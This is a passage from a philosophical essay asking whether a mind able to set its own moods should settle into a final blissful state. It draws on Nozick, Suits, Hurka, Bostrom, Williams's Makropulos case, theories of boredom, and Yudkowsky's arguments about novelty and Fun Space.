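Nobody in the study could answer that the two lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards it as badly flawed for that reason. This is too harsh, because Rowland asked people to explain their answers and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split roughly evenly between the boxes. A better criticism is that a choice between equally pleasant lives can show only that reality counts for something. Someone who is nearly certain that hedonism is true might still pick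 reality, just in case, since they would give up no pleasure by doing so. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that, in comparisons of this kind, people prefer the real life because it does more good for others.

Even so, Rowland's version fits an autopotent mind better than Weijers's does. People often have to choose between comfort and effort, but a mind that can set its own moods can enjoy effort as much as it likes, as Peer does on his climb. The pleasure of a terminal state therefore gives such a mind no reason to stop striving, unless striving uses matter and energy that could produce more pleasure in some simpler form.

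A survey by Hindriks and Douven (2018) comes close to this situation. When they replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how the user feels but not how she perceives the world. The encyclopedia therefore describes it as a different thought experiment, which is correct if the aim is to test hedonism. But an autopotent mind could take the pill and carry on with its work.

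These surveys are weak evidence about what would be good for a mind quite unlike those of the participants, but they do show that premise 1 is far from obvious to the participants themselves.

### Games and chosen obstacles

Games are a harder case for premise 1, because players deliberately make their goals more difficult to reach. The hero of *The Grasshopper* (1978), by the philosopher Bernard Suits, is the insect from Aesop's fable who plays all summer and starves in winter. He defends his life by explaining what games are. A player aims at a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line on a track before anyone else. The rules forbid the most efficient means, such as cutting across the infield. The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits summarises playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

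Suits's Grasshopper imagines a utopia where machines supply every good on demand and all knowledge is already recorded. One inhabitant takes up carpentry, although he could have a house by wishing for it. Another researches questions whose answers he could look up. Both are playing games, whether or not they know it, and the Grasshopper concludes that only games would make such a life worth living.

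The carpenter wants to build a house as well as have one, and a machine can't satisfy that wish by building it for him. So these obstacles aren't pointless, even though he could have the house just by asking. Similarly, a helicopter could take someone to the summit of Everest, but she wouldn't have climbed it.

A stronger form of the objection concerns why the carpenter wants to build. If he builds only because he enjoys it, an autopotent mind could have the same enjoyment without building anything. The game would then be a slow way to produce a feeling, and premise 1 would be true of it after all. Games count against premise 1 only if playing them well has value beyond the enjoyment.

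In *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that achieving something difficult is good in itself, even when the goal is trivial. He thinks a task's difficulty comes partly from its structure. To win at chess, for example, a player needs to control the centre, and to do that she needs to move one piece before another. A complex task contains many of these connections between means and ends, and the player must understand and manage them together. Hurka compares this with knowledge, which seems more valuable as a theory that explains many facts than as a collection of isolated ones. Good games have rules that deliberately create such structure. The activities Hurka describes aim at an end point but get their worth from the process of reaching it, whereas Aristotle valued activities that are complete at every moment.

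Hurka's view gives Kate some reason to be uneasy about Peer. Writing and staging a comic opera involves many connected decisions, while carving another table leg involves only a few, all of which Peer has made before. On Hurka's account, he therefore achieves less at the lathe, however passionately he feels about it. A mind also couldn't cheat by making itself stupid enough to find noughts and crosses hard, because the game would be no more complex than before.

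Not everyone will agree that difficulty has this kind of value. We may admire climbers and chess players because courage and foresight are useful elsewhere in life, and then keep admiring them out of habit. In a solved world, those qualities might no longer be useful elsewhere. Hurka thinks a difficult activity is better still when its goal is good, so he is less enthusiastic than Suits about a life of nothing but games.

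Suits's Grasshopper ends by worrying that the inhabitants of utopia might decide their lives were not worth living if they learned that they were only playing. They might persuade themselves that hand-built houses were better than those built by machines, or that solved problems needed solving again. A mind that understood most things would find it hard to deceive itself like this, so it would have to be content knowing that it was playing.

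### Bostrom's graded answers

Games are only one part of Bostrom's answer to the purposelessness of a solved world. He describes its several levels in order in a conversation with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). He starts with pleasure, which he thinks "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He suspects that people who look down on a life of pleasure would change their minds if they could sample what would be available at technological maturity.

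To pleasure he adds what he calls experience texture. People could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, in understanding truths or in admiring goodness, as in some traditional ideas of heaven. Humbler pleasures would be available too. In a passage of *Deep Utopia* that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea may be worth no less than one you drank a century earlier. (The number is one more than Peer's tally of table legs, so this looks like a nod to Egan.)

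A believer in the four-premise argument could accept all of this, since pleasure and contemplation are states that an autopotent mind could simply enter. Disagreement begins at the next level, activity for its own sake. Bostrom proposes that people adopt "artificial purposes", as golfers do when they try to get a ball into eighteen holes. Such a purpose must include the means of achieving it. A golfer who wanted only to have the ball in the hole would carry it there, so she must want to get it there with a club.

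Some people will find such purposes fake, so Bostrom also describes more natural ones, which a person does not simply invent for herself. Suppose Ann wants Bill's wishes to come true, and Bill wants Ann to do a certain thing herself. She then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can take her place. Bostrom admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey", but thinks subtler versions are common. For example, a tradition may survive only if people, rather than robots, perform its rituals. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech. Even a very good one would disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it.

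A solitary mind would find these purposes harder to come by, because it has nobody like Bill. In a world of autopotent minds, Bill could also choose to drop his wish, and Ann would then lose her purpose. If he adopted the wish just to give her something to do, she may feel that her purpose is as artificial as a game of golf. An old tradition or a promise to someone who has died gives her a firmer purpose, because nobody invented it for her benefit and nobody can cancel it.

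Bostrom also expects people in a solved world to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent needs hide these values now, as the sun hides the stars in the daytime. If he is right, the end of practical necessity would reveal some reasons for action as well as removing others. But he offers little evidence that there are many such values, or that they would occupy a mind for very long.

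Hammerton explains that, according to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if human effort were wholly redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good. If it is enough, his utopia is easier to defend, but so is settling into one final state, because a mind could love and appreciate the good without doing anything more.

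### Whether full knowledge would spoil sport and faith

Alexander accepts much of this picture but doubts that Bostrom's later levels would survive once everything was understood. Weightlifting is exciting, he argues, partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use people's genes and training plans to predict exactly how much they would lift in two years, a few people with ideal genes would compete to follow the perfect plan. One of them could lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Team games might stay exciting for longer, since gusts of wind are hard to predict. But if everyone had a robot body, the richest player would buy the best one, and the contest would mostly be about what the rules allowed.

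This is a serious problem for sport as a spectacle, but less of one for Hurka, because a task can be difficult even when the result is certain. The lifter still has to lift the weight, and a climber who knows she will reach the summit still has to climb. She does lose the suspense. Some players would give up without it, but others might not care, like a pianist practising a piece she is sure she can master.

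Knowledge can also remove difficulty, though. Adults rarely play noughts and crosses with each other because they can see how to force a draw. Chess might look the same to a sufficiently powerful mind. Two such minds could play a game of bluff, in which the best strategy is to choose at random in the right proportions, and neither would know who was going to win. But if both played perfectly, luck would decide the winner. If they wanted a contest of skill, they would have to keep finding games too large for either of them to solve.

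Alexander raises a similar doubt about religion, which Bostrom offers as a source of purposes that no machine can fulfil for us. A vast intelligence might work out which religion is true. If none is true, worship would lose its point for believers. If one is true and everybody knows exactly what each act of worship accomplishes, going to church would be "no more meaningful than doing our taxes". He also asks how anyone could confess and atone if they could delete their sinfulness.

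The objection works against faith if faith requires uncertainty, but it doesn't work against every ritual. A woman who lights a candle each year because her grandmother asked her to doesn't need to be uncertain about how candles work or whether her grandmother will ever know. On Aquinas's account, certainty might not spoil worship either, since souls in heaven see God and no longer need faith.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, which is the idea in the book that Alexander likes best. A climber who fell into a crevasse in such a zone would really die. Alexander wonders what should happen if she changed her mind and called for help. He extends the idea to people who regret knowing too much. They could have the knowledge erased and their intelligence lowered, or live for a century as Napoleon with at most a vague memory of any other life.

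The life as Napoleon closely resembles Nozick's experience machine. People usually hesitate to enter the machine because they want real achievements, but this person enters it to regain a sense of achievement. If he wants only the feeling of struggle, premise 1 applies, and he could have that feeling directly. If he wants a real struggle, a simulated Austerlitz may not provide it, although solving its problems would still take real thought.

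### Three accounts of well-being

How well the argument holds up depends on what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, can accept premise 1, because on that view striving is good only for the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents. Premise 2 matters only because the mind has to know which state is the most pleasant. Premise 3 is plausible, because a mind with full control of its moods could presumably feel the greatest pleasure it is capable of. Delay means less pleasure, as premise 4 requires, unless the mind enjoys itself just as much while it waits.

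Hedonism supports the conclusion only as advice about what is good for the mind itself. Someone who wanted to maximise everyone's pleasure would have a reason to put off their own bliss while others still needed help. Hedonism also does not settle whether the best state is a single experience repeated, as people who favour hedonium usually imagine.

On a desire-based account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Premise 1 is then true of some minds and false of others. If a mind wants to find things out for itself, giving it the answers would frustrate that desire, as when someone fills in the last clues of another person's crossword. Premise 3 is also false of such a mind, because finding things out takes time.

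An autopotent mind could replace that desire with a desire for a state it can reach at once, and premises 1 and 3 would then be true of it. But it would need a reason to make the change. The reader of *Utopic Nightmares* who valued creativity said he would find it morally repugnant to alter his mind so that he no longer cared about learning new things. The change would be a loss by his present desires, even if the altered mind got everything it wanted.

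An objective-list account holds that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. If the list contains only pleasure, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty, premises 1 and 3 can both hold, since an autopotent mind could give itself all of these without a struggle. If the list also includes achievement, as Hurka's would, both premises fail. A mind can give itself a memory of having proved a theorem, and even the skill to prove it, but it can't have proved the theorem without doing the work. Friendship may belong with achievement, because two minds could give themselves affection for each other in a moment but couldn't create a history of years spent together.

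Premise 2 could still be true on such a list if worthwhile achievements became scarcer as the mind learned more. Whether Premise 4 was true would then depend on what was left to achieve. While hard and worthwhile tasks remained, a mind that went straight to its final state would miss the value of doing them, and it might gain nothing in return if it could be happy while it worked.

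## Boredom as a feeling, a signal and a value

The argument for going straight to the best state assumes that the state would still be the best after a million years in it. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that any endless human life would eventually become intolerably boring. An autopotent mind could prevent this by removing its own capacity for boredom. Whether it would lose anything by doing so depends on what boredom is.

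### The Makropulos case

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, which Janáček turned into an opera. The heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tested an elixir of life on her. She is now 342, and nothing gives her any joy. She says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose, which would give her 300 more years, and dies. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes Williams's diagnosis that Elina had already been through everything that could make sense to a woman of 42 with her character.

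In Williams's terms, Elina has lost her "categorical desires", the desires that give a person a reason to be alive. Desires for food, shelter and relief from pain are conditional, because a person has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. She can have them all and still wish that her life were over. Suppose someone seriously considers suicide and decides against it because she wants to see her daughter grow up. That desire is categorical. It can't depend on the assumption that she will be alive, since it settles whether she will be. Williams thought that most people have a web of such desires rather than one great purpose, and that life loses its meaning only when all or most of them are gone.

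Williams argued that one has reason to want an endless life only if the person living it is really oneself and the life offers some hope of satisfying the desires one has now. If Elina keeps her character, only certain sorts of thing can interest her, and she will eventually tire of them all. If her character changes so that new sorts of thing can interest her, it is doubtful that the later woman is still Elina. Even if she is, the Elina of today may have no more reason to want that life than to want a stranger's.

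Samuel Scheffler points out that the argument applies just as well to a very long life as to an endless one, as John Danaher reports in a piece for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. It therefore applies to a mind that expects to last only a billion years. No one knows how soon boredom would set in. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find three centuries implausibly short, and they agree with the philosopher Connie Rosati that much depends on temperament, because some people find almost everything interesting and others are content with very little.

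### Pleasures that renew themselves

In an earlier reply to Williams, John Martin Fischer distinguished self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A self-exhausting pleasure is one a person doesn't want again, such as the satisfaction of finally seeing a famous ruin. A repeatable pleasure comes back if she leaves enough time between occasions. Good food, music, sex and meditation are supposed to be like this. Anyone who ate the same dinner every hour would come to hate it, but a person who has it twice a year may enjoy it for as long as she lives. If so, a person whose character stays fixed doesn't have to end up bored.

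Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin support the point with Corliss Lamont's remark that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Water is a poor example because the desire for it is about as conditional as a desire can be. People drink water to stay alive, but hardly anyone would call it a reason to live. Music is a better example, since a person might well live for it.

The two philosophers also list projects that look outward, such as curing diseases, writing novels and making friends. New viruses and new novels keep appearing, but the philosophers suspect that Williams pictures a person's interests as a library with a fixed stock of books, which an immortal reader must eventually finish. In a solved world, new viruses would not give people projects, because machines would deal with each one before anyone took it on. Friendship would last much better as a project, since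 it would be odd for someone who has had many friends to say they had got everything there is to get from friendship.

Bostrom makes a similar point about life at technological maturity. In the passage about tea that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he distinguishes how interesting something is from how enjoyable it is. A person might exhaust what they can find interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, and the supply of profound truths within human reach may also be limited. But a person can enjoy tea again and again, even though it offers no great revelation.

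This is good evidence that repetition need not wear a pleasure out. Williams could accept it and still reply that tea is worth having while one is alive but gives nobody a reason to live. A hedonist would answer that enough small pleasures do add up to a reason. Williams's remark about the web of desires makes this answer hard to dismiss, because he never required any single desire to be enough to keep a person going by itself.

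### The best case for Williams

Critics have often accused Williams of asking more of an endless life than of an ordinary one. He wanted immortality to contain something that would make boredom "unthinkable". Burley (2009) reports Fischer's objection that nobody demands this of a finite life, which can include plenty of boredom and still be worth living. Aaron Smuts objected that people's categorical desires already change over the years, with new ones overlapping the old, and that an immortal's desires could change in the same way.

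Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), thinks that both objections miss the best version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who pursues a categorical desire will exhaust it in a finite time.
2. Each person has only a finite number of categorical desires that she could genuinely take up.
3. So a person who lives for ever will run out of them.
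4. A person who has run out of them is permanently and intolerably bored, and has no reason to live.

On this reading, Williams predicts a crisis that mortals usually die too early to face, and he doesn't hold immortal lives to a higher standard. The boredom in premise 4 is what Gorman calls "insurmountable overall boredom", in which a person feels, correctly, that nothing left in the world could hold her interest. It differs from temporary boredom and from losing interest in one pursuit, as when a collector tires of coins and turns to something else.

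Gorman defends premise 2 against the obvious objection that there is no end of things to do. The defence uses an idea from Williams's other writings, that people have to deliberate from what they already are. An immortal who had tired of everything might take up Japanese because she needed something to live for. Her interest in it would be like an air passenger's interest in finding her seat, which comes entirely from wanting to get to London. A pursuit can give someone a reason to live only if she identifies with it, and her character and history may limit how many she can identify with.

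Gorman also explains how a person could use up an interest. To be interested in something is to have ways of engaging with it, such as assessing it, remembering it or deciding how to deal with it. After a hundred viewings, a favourite film is as good as ever, but the viewer has no ways left to engage with it. Gorman therefore thinks that Fischer's repeatable pleasures don't solve the problem of boredom, because boredom is a response to a lack of interest, and more pleasure does not supply interest.

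Gorman builds this argument but rejects premise 1. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can want the same thing again once she succeeds, and each attempt brings new problems. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will face different needs as the people around her change. A musician who wants to master every instrument is worse off, even if she keeps inventing new ones, because a trumpet with a slightly longer bell offers little that an ordinary trumpet doesn't. Forgetting might also help. After a thousand years away from the piano, a person could start again with fresh interest, though some people would lose heart if they suspected they had been through it all before.

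Gorman concludes that some people could enjoy living for ever, but that nobody has good grounds for thinking she is one of them. Optimists tend to be confident that they are. Derek Parfit told a colleague that he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but a human lifetime is too short to show that he never would. Some defenders of Williams add that repeatedly wanting to live another day is different from wanting to live for ever. The difference matters because a mind choosing a final state must commit to it for eternity in advance, while a mind that goes on seeking new experience can keep reconsidering.

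### Deleting the boredom

Premise 4 claims both that a person without categorical desires will be miserable and that she will have no reason to live. The first claim is psychological, and it need not be true if human nature becomes fully malleable, as Bostrom supposes. A mind could then keep its character for ever, repeat what it liked and never feel bored.

Removing boredom through self-modification looks like a plain improvement in one kind of case. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish "content-boredom", in which a person has no categorical desires left, from "motivation-boredom", in which she has them but can't find the energy to act on them. The philosopher Todd May fears that immortals would care less about their choices, since there would always be time to make the others later. A mind that lost its energy in this way could restore it, and the change would serve desires it already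 had.

Content-boredom is different, because it is a reaction to having run out of interests, and removing the feeling doesn't restore them. Gorman mentions an Eternally Sleeping Beauty, who has no categorical desires but isn't bored, since she is asleep. A mind that had run out of interests and then deleted its boredom would be in the same position, except awake. It wouldn't suffer, but on Williams's view it would still have no reason to go on.

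A mind in a final state of bliss might reply that it has a reason to go on living, because it wants the bliss to continue. Williams doubted that a bare desire to stay alive could keep anyone going without some further desire to give it content, but wanting more of a particular experience seems to be such a desire. If the mind didn't care whether the bliss continued, it would resemble the liberated person of the early Buddhist texts, who craves neither to exist nor to stop existing, and Buddhists don't regard that as a failing.

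The mind could also edit itself to have new interests. Gorman's worry about alienation wouldn't quite apply, because after the edit the mind would love its new work for its own sake, whatever its motive for making the edit. But the other half of Williams's dilemma would remain, because the earlier mind would need some reason to want the life of a successor with such different passions. Williams conceded that a person might come to care about a remote future self if she could see the series of changes that led there. A mind that let each interest grow out of the last would therefore be better placed to care about its future selves than Egan's Peer, whose exoself picks his vocations at random.

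### Boredom and boringness

Bostrom argues that people in a solved world could abolish boredom, which is a feeling, but not boringness, which is a property of an activity or a life and remains even when nobody feels bored. The writer Calum Chace, in a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports Bostrom's example of Peer, who works at a lathe and isn't remotely bored, though his life is profoundly boring.

It isn't obvious what boringness is, apart from a tendency to bore people. Timothy Chappell, whom Gorman quotes, points out that repetition doesn't explain it, because whether two evenings at the same opera count as a repetition depends on how one describes them. Gorman's account of interest suggests that an activity is boring for someone when she has already used every way she has of engaging with it. On this account, boringness depends on a mind's abilities and memories, so a mind could make its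 life less boring by learning to notice more or by forgetting what it had done, but not by cheering itself up.

Yao (2015) argues in *Boredom and the Divided Mind* that boredom, like fear, can be accurate or inaccurate. Her main example comes from John Rawls, who imagined a mathematician whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass. The grass-counter is baffling because his activity is so dull, not because it is pointless, since jigsaw puzzles are pointless too and people easily understand why others do them. Yao suggests that either his mind is on something else or he isn't seeing the activity as it is. She finds the idea of being "unborable", a word from a David Foster Wallace novel, unsettling, because a person who was fascinated by everything, whatever it was like, would not be responding to any of it.

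Harry Frankfurt's view of value supports the opposite conclusion. He holds that things become valuable to people because people care about them. If he is right, a person who could not be bored would be better off in any circumstances, since she would find something of value wherever she looked. Peer and his companion Kate disagree about the same question.

Yao's charge of inaccuracy is harder to make against Peer than against the grass-counter, because Peer is paying attention and knows exactly how many table legs he has made. If he is mistaken about anything, it is how interesting table legs are, and Frankfurt would deny that there is a fact about that. On Gorman's account there is one, because Peer has no new way to engage with the next leg.

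Even so, a boring life may not be a bad one. Yao observes that people are often bored by things they know are worth doing, such as queuing to renew a driving licence, and absorbed by television they know is worthless. A critic of Peer must also claim that a boring life is worse for the person living it, even if he never notices that it is boring. Someone who believes in an objective list of goods can make this claim, but a hedonist can't, and will see Peer's immunity to boredom as purely a benefit.

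### Boredom as a fault

A hedonist sees boredom as a fault that a mind may remove once it is safe to do so. Yao notes that bored people eat when they aren't hungry, fiddle with things until they break and pick fights. Boredom also keeps people from doing what they believe is best. The character in Wallace's novel who coins "unborable" thinks that someone immune to boredom could accomplish anything.

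Yao answers that a tendency to boredom often comes with qualities worth having. Sherlock Holmes is easily bored because his mind is so quick, and Watson, who isn't easily bored, lacks that quickness. A person who takes in a scene at a glance will want a new one sooner. This is a fair defence of bored people, but it gives an autopotent mind little reason to stay like them. In Holmes the quickness and the misery come together. A mind that could edit each separately might keep the quickness, notice at once that a case held nothing new, and still feel cheerful.

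If boredom is only a fault, a mind should remove the unpleasant feeling as soon as nothing useful depends on it, but it can keep the ability to tell new experiences from old ones.

### Boredom as a signal

Boredom may serve a useful function for a long time. Yao draws on the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who treat many emotions as special-purpose mechanisms, each sensitive to an important aspect of life. Jealousy, for example, responds to a possible loss of affection. Interest and boredom could similarly track novelty and repetition, with boredom signalling that a person's effort is no longer productive.

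A reader of *Utopic Nightmares*, the essay that proposed editing boredom out, replied with a toy model of this idea. An agent estimates at each time $t$ how many future states it could still reach. Call this number $V(t)$. Death gets the lowest score, because a dead agent can't affect anything. The agent tries to increase $V$, and its feelings at each step are

$$R(t)=V(t)-V(t-1)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is zero, the agent feels pleasure when its options grow, pain when they shrink and nothing when they stay the same. If $c$ is positive, it can stand still in endless bliss. If $c$ is negative, standing still hurts. The critic thinks that human beings have a strongly negative $c$, which is why they suffer so much from boredom, and that evolution gave it to them because it helped them survive.

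In this model, $V$ measures how well the agent is doing, while $R$ measures only how it feels. The critic objects to deleting boredom because an agent that raised its own $c$ would feel better without being better off. The critic also compares boredom to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse option. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local maximum, like a walker who has climbed the nearest hill and can't reach the mountain beyond without first going down.

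However, adding the same constant to the reward for every action doesn't change which action has the highest reward, so a negative $c$ will not make the agent try anything new unless it also triggers a change in behaviour, such as a random move after a long bad spell. It could even make the agent prefer death. Suppose that $V$ stands at 1,000 and can go no higher, that $c$ is −1, and that the agent cares about the sum of its future rewards. Death would reduce that sum by about 1,000 once, while staying alive would reduce it by 1 at every step, so death would give the higher total if the agent would otherwise live for much more than a thousand further steps. Elina Makropulos is in much the same position, because her boredom no longer leads her to try anything new and only makes it worse to go on.

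On the signal account, a mind should keep its boredom while there may be something better to find, and has no use for it afterwards. Those who discussed the model disagreed about whether a mind could ever know it had reached that point. *Utopic Nightmares* holds that a precise enough understanding of the emotions would reveal which peaks were only local. One reader insisted that a mind can recognise a local peak only by walking far enough away from it, and warned that the landscape may shift, as it did for the dinosaurs.

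A mind can sometimes prove that an option is the best without trying the others. For example, a little algebra proves that $x(10-x)$ is greatest when $x$ is 5. But the proof requires knowing the whole function. A mind that could read its own code might know the function that governs its pleasure, and so might prove that it could not feel any greater pleasure. It would find it much harder to prove that there was no better friendship, theorem or piece of music to find.

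A mind might still need the information that boredom provides without needing the feeling. A driver can read a fuel gauge without suffering as the tank empties, and a mind could keep a running estimate of what it was missing. The critic's caution about removing things before anyone fully understands their purpose would apply here, so it would be sensible to run the estimate alongside the boredom for a good while before switching the boredom off.

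### Novelty as a final value

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He accepts that boredom probably evolved to make people explore. But he thinks people now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex with birth control even though sex evolved for reproduction. He thinks they would go on wanting novelty if exploration no longer brought them anything else.

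He is concerned with how boredom ought to work in the long run, and is not defending it exactly as people feel it, which he expects depends on crude cues like surprise and effort. He defines something as novel if it contains an element that one can learn and that earlier insights don't already cover. A video game level with slightly recoloured pixels is therefore not novel. Breathing doesn't teach anybody anything either, but it would be absurd to want to give it up for that reason.

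Yudkowsky therefore asks for novelty only at a middle level. Below it are processes like breathing and cell division, which support everything else but have too few variations to avoid repetition. Above it are activities like reasoning from evidence and caring about other minds, which never change in themselves but allow an immense variety of particular thoughts and acts. A scientist who got bored with changing her beliefs to fit her observations, and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum, would be seeking novelty at the wrong level.

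Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a conscious chess computer. Each game seems new to it until it gains access to its own program and watches itself run the same evaluation and the same sorting routine on every move. He admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would make every problem seem like one more thing to solve by being intelligent. He doesn't expect this to happen, because knowing in outline how learning works hasn't made him tired of learning, and a mind that can edit itself could keep itself from getting bored with its own basic workings. A reader adds that a musician who can analyse a Bach partita completely may still love to play it.

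Other readers propose a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with what they do as a means to something else. Driving is far more complicated than breathing, yet drivers hardly notice it as long as they want to get somewhere. The rule fits everyday life well, but it would help little in a solved world, where hardly anything is a means to anything else. A mind there would still need to know which activities it may repeat among those it does for their own sake.

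The boundaries of the middle level are vague, and two of Bostrom's suggestions fall near them. According to Astral Codex Ten, he proposes that people who have run out of art could adjust their standards of interest slightly to appreciate ever finer differences. Yudkowsky would ask whether those differences had anything to teach. He imagines aliens who never get bored because a new shade of pixel is enough for them, and says that to a human they would seem to be doing the same thing over and over. Bostrom also compares a civilisation that can grow no further to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules. A spectator would find novelty there while still working out the rules, but after understanding them might see only changes as trivial as a new shade of pixel.

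By this standard, Peer's life is better than his time making table legs suggests. He stopped learning anything from that work long ago, but his moves from neurology to opera to group theory each gave him a great deal to learn.

### Hanson's objection

In the first comment under *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether the essay's concept of boredom is the human one or just Yudkowsky's. He says many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, sex and status. When they want something new, such as a new car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

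One commenter replies that Hanson looks at people's lives too broadly to see their variety. The successful people he describes don't eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema, and they would find a life as repetitive as one level of a video game unbearable. Another argues that these people do learn, without calling it learning, because much of the fun of a game comes from working something out. A third suggests that people value novelty mostly when they think about their lives in the abstract, and forget it from day to day.

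The reply about food and films shows that people want variety, but Hanson can accept that, because appetite could explain it without any love of insight. As another reader says, strawberries become appealing again after six months, though there is nothing new to learn from them. Hanson's claim is about why people want new things, and only the reply about hidden learning addresses it. That reply is plausible for games but much less so for the yearly car. Yudkowsky's levels may also make his view too easy to defend. If someone is content to repeat something, Yudkowsky can always say that it belongs to the level where repetition is allowed. To rule that out, he would need a way to identify the middle level without first checking what bores people.

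Hanson's objection counts against calling novelty a final value of humans in general, but it doesn't refute the idea that some people hold it as one. What a mind should do about its boredom therefore depends on whether it values novelty for its own sake. A mind that does would lose something, by its own standards, if it edited that value away, however contented it felt afterwards. It could still remove the misery of boredom, since a person can want to hear new music without suffering whenever she hears the old. But Yudkowsky's argument gives a mind that never valued novelty no reason to start, and such a mind does nothing wrong by repeating what works.

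A society might contain minds of both sorts. One reader of the essay compares people who can happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and points out that increasingly complex entertainment would use more and more energy. The reader suggests splitting the energy supply equally, so that those who want complexity could use their half as fast as they liked, while the *Mario Kart* players could make theirs last for a subjectively longer life.

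## Whether novelty can run out

A mind that values novelty for its own sake can keep enjoying it only while there is something new left to learn. Learning uses up novelty, so a mind that learned extremely well might run short of it sooner than one that learned slowly.

### How learning uses up what there is to learn

Yudkowsky explains the worry with the Rubik's Cube, in both his 2002 essay and *Complex Novelty*. An intelligent person who had never seen one would learn a great deal from her first scrambled cube. She would discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements can't be reached. A second scrambled cube might still be hard enough to enjoy, but it would surprise her less. Learning is fun, Yudkowsky writes, but "you can't have the same stroke of genius twice". A bigger cube would teach her less than the first, and he doubts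 that even a four-dimensional version would add anything as fundamental.

This problem is worse for a mind that generalises better. Yudkowsky calls an insight deep if it makes many later problems easier, so deeper insights spoil more of them. In the 2002 essay, he imagines a human who finds the four-dimensional cube a totally new problem, while a more intelligent mind sees one it has already solved. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would soon bore a person. If no other factor mattered, a superintelligence would run out of fun fastest, and the remedy would be to become stupid enough to find every familiar task a new challenge.

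### Yudkowsky's growing Fun Space

Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee can't understand the Rubik's Cube at all. His "Fun Space" consists of the problems and activities hard enough to engage a given mind and easy enough for it to learn from. When a mind improves, some problems become trivial and leave this space, but others that were impossible come within reach. Someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes how such moves combine.

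Yudkowsky thinks the gains outweigh the losses. In his 2002 essay, he suggests that Fun Space grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly, judging by the change from apes to humans, but he admits that he can't prove it. The number of problems that can be stated grows exponentially with the length of the statement. He would need a more mathematical theory than he had to show that the number of problems a mind can comprehend, or the amount of fun, also grows exponentially.

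The evidence from apes is thin because it covers only the step from apes to humans, which may have been unusual. Humans acquired language and writing as well as larger brains, and it isn't clear that a further increase in intelligence would bring anything comparable. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky says he doesn't think there is a size beyond which larger minds stop gaining new kinds of insight, but he doesn't defend this view. He thinks Egan believes the opposite, that humans can already understand anything that can be understood. If Egan is right, a superintelligence would work through our problems faster than we do, but it would find no new ones that are beyond us in principle.

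If $N$ measures the size of a mind, the number of problems it can represent grows like $2^N$. *Complex Novelty* argues that much slower growth would be enough to keep a mind from running out of novelty. Yudkowsky thinks that even if Fun Space, the set of worthwhile problems, grew only like $N^2$, it would contain more than anyone could get through at a fixed level. Suppose a mind of size 1,000 has a million worthwhile problems and solves one a day. If it stayed that size, it would finish them in about 2,700 years. Growing to size 1,001 would give it another 2,001 problems, enough for five and a half years, so it would never run out if it grew by one unit every five years.

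Yudkowsky expects most minds to move up a level long before they have explored the one they are on, and thinks this would be one of the few sad things about such a life. He also considers how Fun Space might instead collapse, with a mind collecting all the insights as deep as those in the Rubik's Cube, then the shallower ones, until only facts like 845 × 109 = 92,105 were left. He points out that any list of the deep insights known so far will be finite, and that this is no evidence that the list is complete. He is right, but it is also no evidence that more remain to be found.

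### The Busy Beaver numbers

Yudkowsky's positive evidence comes from a problem about Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of instructions. The table has an entry for each of the machine's "states", so the number of states measures how complicated the machine is. Some machines never halt. The Busy Beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with $n$ states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the values for one to four states as 1, 6, 21 and 107.

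No program can compute $S(n)$ for every $n$. If one could, it could also determine whether any machine halts, by running the machine for $S(n)$ steps and checking whether it had stopped. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all machines.

Yudkowsky infers that larger and larger machines keep showing new and interesting kinds of behaviour. Part of this inference can be made exact. Suppose a mind had a finite stock of methods that correctly settled whether a machine halts, for all but finitely many machines. It could list the exceptions with their answers, and the methods and the list together would settle every case, which Turing showed is impossible. Any finite stock of reliable methods therefore leaves infinitely many machines unsettled. Yudkowsky calls his own version of the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

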